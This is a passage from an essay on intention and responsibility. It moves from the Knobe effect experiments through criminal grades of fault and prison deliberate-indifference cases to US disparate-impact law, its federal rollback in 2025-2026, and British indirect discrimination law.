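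One Persian-language replication attempt, *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب*, gave 16 different stories to 416 Iranian students and found no such asymmetry for any story. Only 26 students read each story, but that should be enough to detect a gap as large as the German one. The effect may therefore depend on culture, translation or the choice of story.

### Why people call the harm intentional

Knobe thinks moral expectations influence these answers. In a version he developed with Dean Pettit, people compare the chairman's attitude with the one they think he should have. Suppose we measure attitudes from −10 (strongly against) to +10 (strongly in favour). The chairman is at zero in both stories. If people think he should be at −5 about harming the environment, he is more willing than he should be, and they call the harm intentional. If they think he should be at +5 about helping it, he falls short,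 and they give him no credit.

In *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, Machery (2008) proposed that people see the harm as a cost the chairman accepts in return for profit, and think such costs are incurred intentionally. This explanation does not depend on morality. In one of his examples, a man orders the largest smoothie and learns that it now costs a dollar more. He says he doesn't care, and nearly everyone agrees that he paid the extra dollar intentionally. When the smoothie instead comes with a free commemorative cup that he doesn't care about, far fewer people say he got the cup intentionally.

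The philosopher Ron Mallon replied with stories in which people still called the bad effect intentional even though it was not plausibly a drawback for the person acting. These responses count against Machery's account as a complete explanation, although the smoothie example suggests that trade-offs have some influence. Kirfel and Phillips (2022) describe several other explanations, and researchers have not settled on one.

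On Knobe's account, a speaker who says that an economy "means" to harm people it no longer needs is partly complaining that someone should have been more reluctant to cause the harm. That complaint makes sense about a minister or a company's board, but not about a market, which has no attitude to criticise. On Machery's account, the speaker implies that someone saw the harm and accepted it for the sake of a gain. A treasury that cuts pensions may have done this, but when thousands of customers switch to a cheaper brand, perhaps nobody has.

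Far fewer people say that it was the chairman's *intention* to harm the environment than say that he harmed it intentionally. Ordinary speakers therefore seem to accept something like Bratman's distinction between what people intend and what they do intentionally, so these experiments do not show that the philosophers' distinction is mistaken. Two people who argue about whether a factory owner harmed her workers "intentionally" may agree about everything she knew and wanted.

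### Four grades of fault

Criminal law reduces this confusion by using several grades of fault. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a guide for state legislatures, has four. Suppose a contractor blows up a derelict warehouse and kills a man sleeping inside.

If the contractor wanted to kill the man inside, he acted with purpose. If he had seen the man go in but only wanted to clear the site on time, he acted with knowledge, because he was practically certain that the explosion would kill someone. If he knew that people sometimes slept there and skipped the search to save an hour, he was reckless, meaning that he consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk. If it never occurred to him that anyone might be inside, but a reasonable contractor would have checked, he was negligent.

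Under the code, the contractor is guilty of murder in the first two cases, even though double effect would distinguish them. Recklessness normally makes the crime manslaughter, and negligence makes it negligent homicide, which carries a lighter sentence. But a reckless killing also counts as murder if it shows "extreme indifference to the value of human life", so the code can treat indifference as seriously as wanting someone dead.

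Engels was right that knowledge can be enough for murder. His charge of social murder would still fail in court, because prosecutors must connect a particular person's conduct to a particular death. Criminal law also doesn't punish people for failing to act unless they had a legal duty to, and a mill owner who dismissed workers in a slump had no such duty to keep feeding them.

### Deliberate indifference in prisons

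American prison officials have a duty to provide medical care to prisoners. In *Estelle v. Gamble* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that "deliberate indifference" to a prisoner's serious medical needs violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Prisoners can't find their own doctor, so if the authorities don't treat them, nobody will. This reasoning resembles Goodin's argument that people have special duties to those who depend on them.

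The Court defined the standard in *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994). Dee Farmer, a transgender woman, said that another prisoner had beaten and raped her after federal officials placed her among the general population of a high-security men's prison. The Court held that officials are liable if they know that a prisoner faces a substantial risk of serious harm and fail to take reasonable steps to prevent it. They need not want the harm or be sure it will happen. Officials who should have noticed the risk but did not are not liable, so the standard matches criminal recklessness rather than negligence. If a risk was obvious, a jury may infer that officials knew about it.

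Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the result but objected to requiring any guilty state of mind. He argued that if a legislature underfunded a prison, conditions could become barbaric without any prison official being at fault, and prisoners would suffer just as much. His objection is close to Young's view that harm can be unjust even when nobody whose decisions led to it deserves blame.

This protection hardly extends beyond people in custody. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), social workers received repeated reports that a father was beating his young son, but they left the boy with him, and a later beating caused severe brain damage. The Court held that the constitutional guarantee of due process generally gives people no right to government aid, even when they need it to stay alive. An American prisoner therefore has a constitutional right to food and medical care that an unemployed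 person outside prison lacks.

### Looking at effects and looking for a purpose

Discrimination law deals most directly with harm to a group that nobody was targeting. American courts have treated such harm differently under civil rights statutes than under the Constitution.

*Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) concerned a North Carolina power station that had openly kept Black workers in its lowest-paid department until 1965. The company then required workers to have a high-school diploma or pass general tests to get better jobs. In 1960, 34% of the state's white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of its Black men. White employees without diplomas were already doing these jobs well, so the diploma was a poor measure of the ability to do them.

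The lower courts found that Duke Power had not adopted the requirements in order to discriminate. The Supreme Court still ruled against the company under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, reasoning that Congress had directed the law at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". Lawyers call this kind of liability "disparate impact".

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and a claim now has three steps. Suppose a warehouse in Ohio makes applicants lift 40 kilograms. If 160 of 200 men pass and 40 of 100 women pass, the women's pass rate is 40%, half the men's rate of 80%. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat any ratio below four-fifths as a sign of adverse impact. Once the women show that the test causes the gap, the warehouse must show that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the women can still win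 by showing that the warehouse refused an equally effective alternative, such as a trolley, that would exclude fewer women.

In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that gave veterans who passed a civil service exam absolute priority over everyone else who passed. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney, who had worked for the state for 12 years, repeatedly lost jobs and promotions to veterans with lower scores. The Court accepted that legislators must have known the law would hurt women. But it held that the law would violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection only if they had chosen it at least partly "because of" its harm to women, not merely "in spite of" it.

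Knobe's chairman acts in spite of the harm, so a court applying *Feeney* would find no discriminatory purpose, even though most people say he caused the harm intentionally. The same applies to a legislature that abolishes a cash grant to save money, knowing that most recipients are Black. If it would have made the same cut whoever received the grant, the recipients have no claim under *Feeney*.

### The American retreat from disparate impact

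In April 2025, President Donald Trump made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". His executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and told the attorney general to begin repealing the rules that many of those cases rely on.

The retreat has gone furthest under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money, such as schools and hospitals. Disparate-impact liability under Title VI came from agencies' regulations, so agencies could remove it themselves. The Justice Department did so in December 2025, and the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) followed in June. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported a similar change in July, and LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates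 Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reported one at the health department the same month. Harvard EELP, a Harvard Law School programme that tracks federal rules, also lists the interior, commerce and agriculture departments.

People harmed by these effects cannot enforce the old rules themselves. According to the National Law Review, only the government has been able to bring disparate-impact cases under Title VI since a Supreme Court decision in 2001. Patients or pupils must prove intentional discrimination or find another law that helps them.

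Title VII is harder to change because Congress put disparate impact in the statute. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces it, has instead stopped pursuing such cases. The law firm Dorsey (2025) reports that in September 2025 the EEOC told its investigators to close every pending charge that relied on disparate impact. *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026) reports that the commission also voted in October 2026 to withdraw its 2012 guidance on how employers should treat applicants with criminal records.

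The government's fullest legal argument is *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion issued in June by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The office argues that an unequal effect should lead to liability only when it reveals a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. An employer would only have to show that a practice was a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose. Workers who proposed an alternative would have to prove that it was equally effective, including in cost. If the trolley cost the Ohio warehouse a few hundred dollars and worked no better than hiring stronger people, the women might lose.

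This reading brings *Griggs* much closer to *Feeney*, but it is hard to reconcile with the ruling in *Griggs* against an employer after courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that the finding was doubtful, because Duke Power had segregated its workforce and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That may explain why the justices were suspicious, but their stated reason was that good intentions would not make the requirements lawful. The office has better support from *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases that suggest intentional discrimination.

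The opinion does not bind the courts. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Violate Constitution* notes that workers can still bring private claims under Title VII and state law, and that some states have strengthened their own laws. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that 14 state attorneys general promised in September 2026 to keep enforcing civil rights protections. As of late 2026, disparate impact law still applied to American employers, but workers had to enforce it with little federal help.

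The Supreme Court may soon say more about how effects relate to intent. ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) reports that in October the Court agreed to hear a challenge to admissions rules in Montgomery County, Maryland. Parents say that officials designed the rules to disadvantage Asian American children. Lower courts dismissed the case because those children still won a larger share of places than their share of applicants. The justices will decide whether people who allege intentional discrimination must also show disproportionate harm. *Griggs* raised the reverse problem, since the harm was clear but the intent was not.

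### Indirect discrimination in Britain

Britain's Equality Act 2010 prohibits "indirect discrimination" even when it is unintended. An employer breaks the law if a rule it applies to everyone puts people of a particular race, sex, age or other protected group at a disadvantage, and the employer cannot show that the rule is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim".

A British tribunal would therefore ask whether the warehouse really needed the lifting test and whether the benefit was great enough to justify excluding so many women. The Court of Appeal held in *Heskett v Secretary of State for Justice* (2020) that saving money is not, by itself, a legitimate aim, although an employer's need to live within its means can be. The distinction is hard to apply, because almost any saving helps an employer live within its means, but it does mean that an employer cannot defend a rule just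 by showing that it is cheaper.

Claimants do not have to explain why a rule has an unequal effect. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered a test that civil servants had to pass before promotion. Ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The court held that the claimants only had to show a link between the test and the disadvantage. An employer could still defend the test by showing that it was justified.

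Intent affects what claimants can win. If a British employer did not mean to discriminate, the tribunal must consider a declaration or a recommendation before it awards compensation. In the United States, workers who win a disparate-impact case under Title VII can recover lost pay or get a practice changed, but they can claim punitive damages or compensation for distress only if the discrimination was intentional. Both countries can therefore require an employer to correct unintended harm while treating that employer less harshly than one who meant to cause it.

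### Whether liability should require intent

The best argument against liability without intent is that it may encourage deliberate discrimination. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against the candidates who would have won promotion. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that employers are constantly tempted to discriminate in this way, because nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others. Accusing an employer of discrimination may also seem unfair when it chose a sensible test in good faith.

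*Ricci* shows that the danger is real, though a single case can't show how common it is. The executive order overstates the problem when it describes disparate impact as creating a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination. A gap in the figures has never been enough to win a case if an employer could justify its requirement and nobody could suggest a better one. But employers may settle, or abandon a good test, to avoid an expensive trial they would have won.

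One argument for liability without intent is that workers rarely have access to an employer's motives, and losing a job harms them just as much whatever those motives were. A rule that punishes only intent also gives employers little reason to find out whom their decisions hurt, since an owner who never asks for the estimates can't be acting because of them. An owner who is liable for unjustified effects is no longer protected by not knowing about them. The manufacturer of the biased health-care algorithm, for example, helped to correct it only after Obermeyer and colleagues had measured the harm.

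Liability for effects is therefore easiest to defend when an employer could remove a barrier at little cost. It is harder to defend when the barrier serves an important purpose and the employer could equalise the results only by choosing people by race or sex.

Even the British version would do little for people whom an economy no longer needed, because being unneeded is not a protected characteristic, as sex and age are. Older staff might have a discrimination claim if a company replaced them with software and kept its younger staff, but not if it replaced everyone. Scotland and Wales go a little further by requiring many public bodies to consider how their major decisions could reduce inequalities caused by poverty. That duty gives poor people no individual right to support, and it does not apply to private employers.
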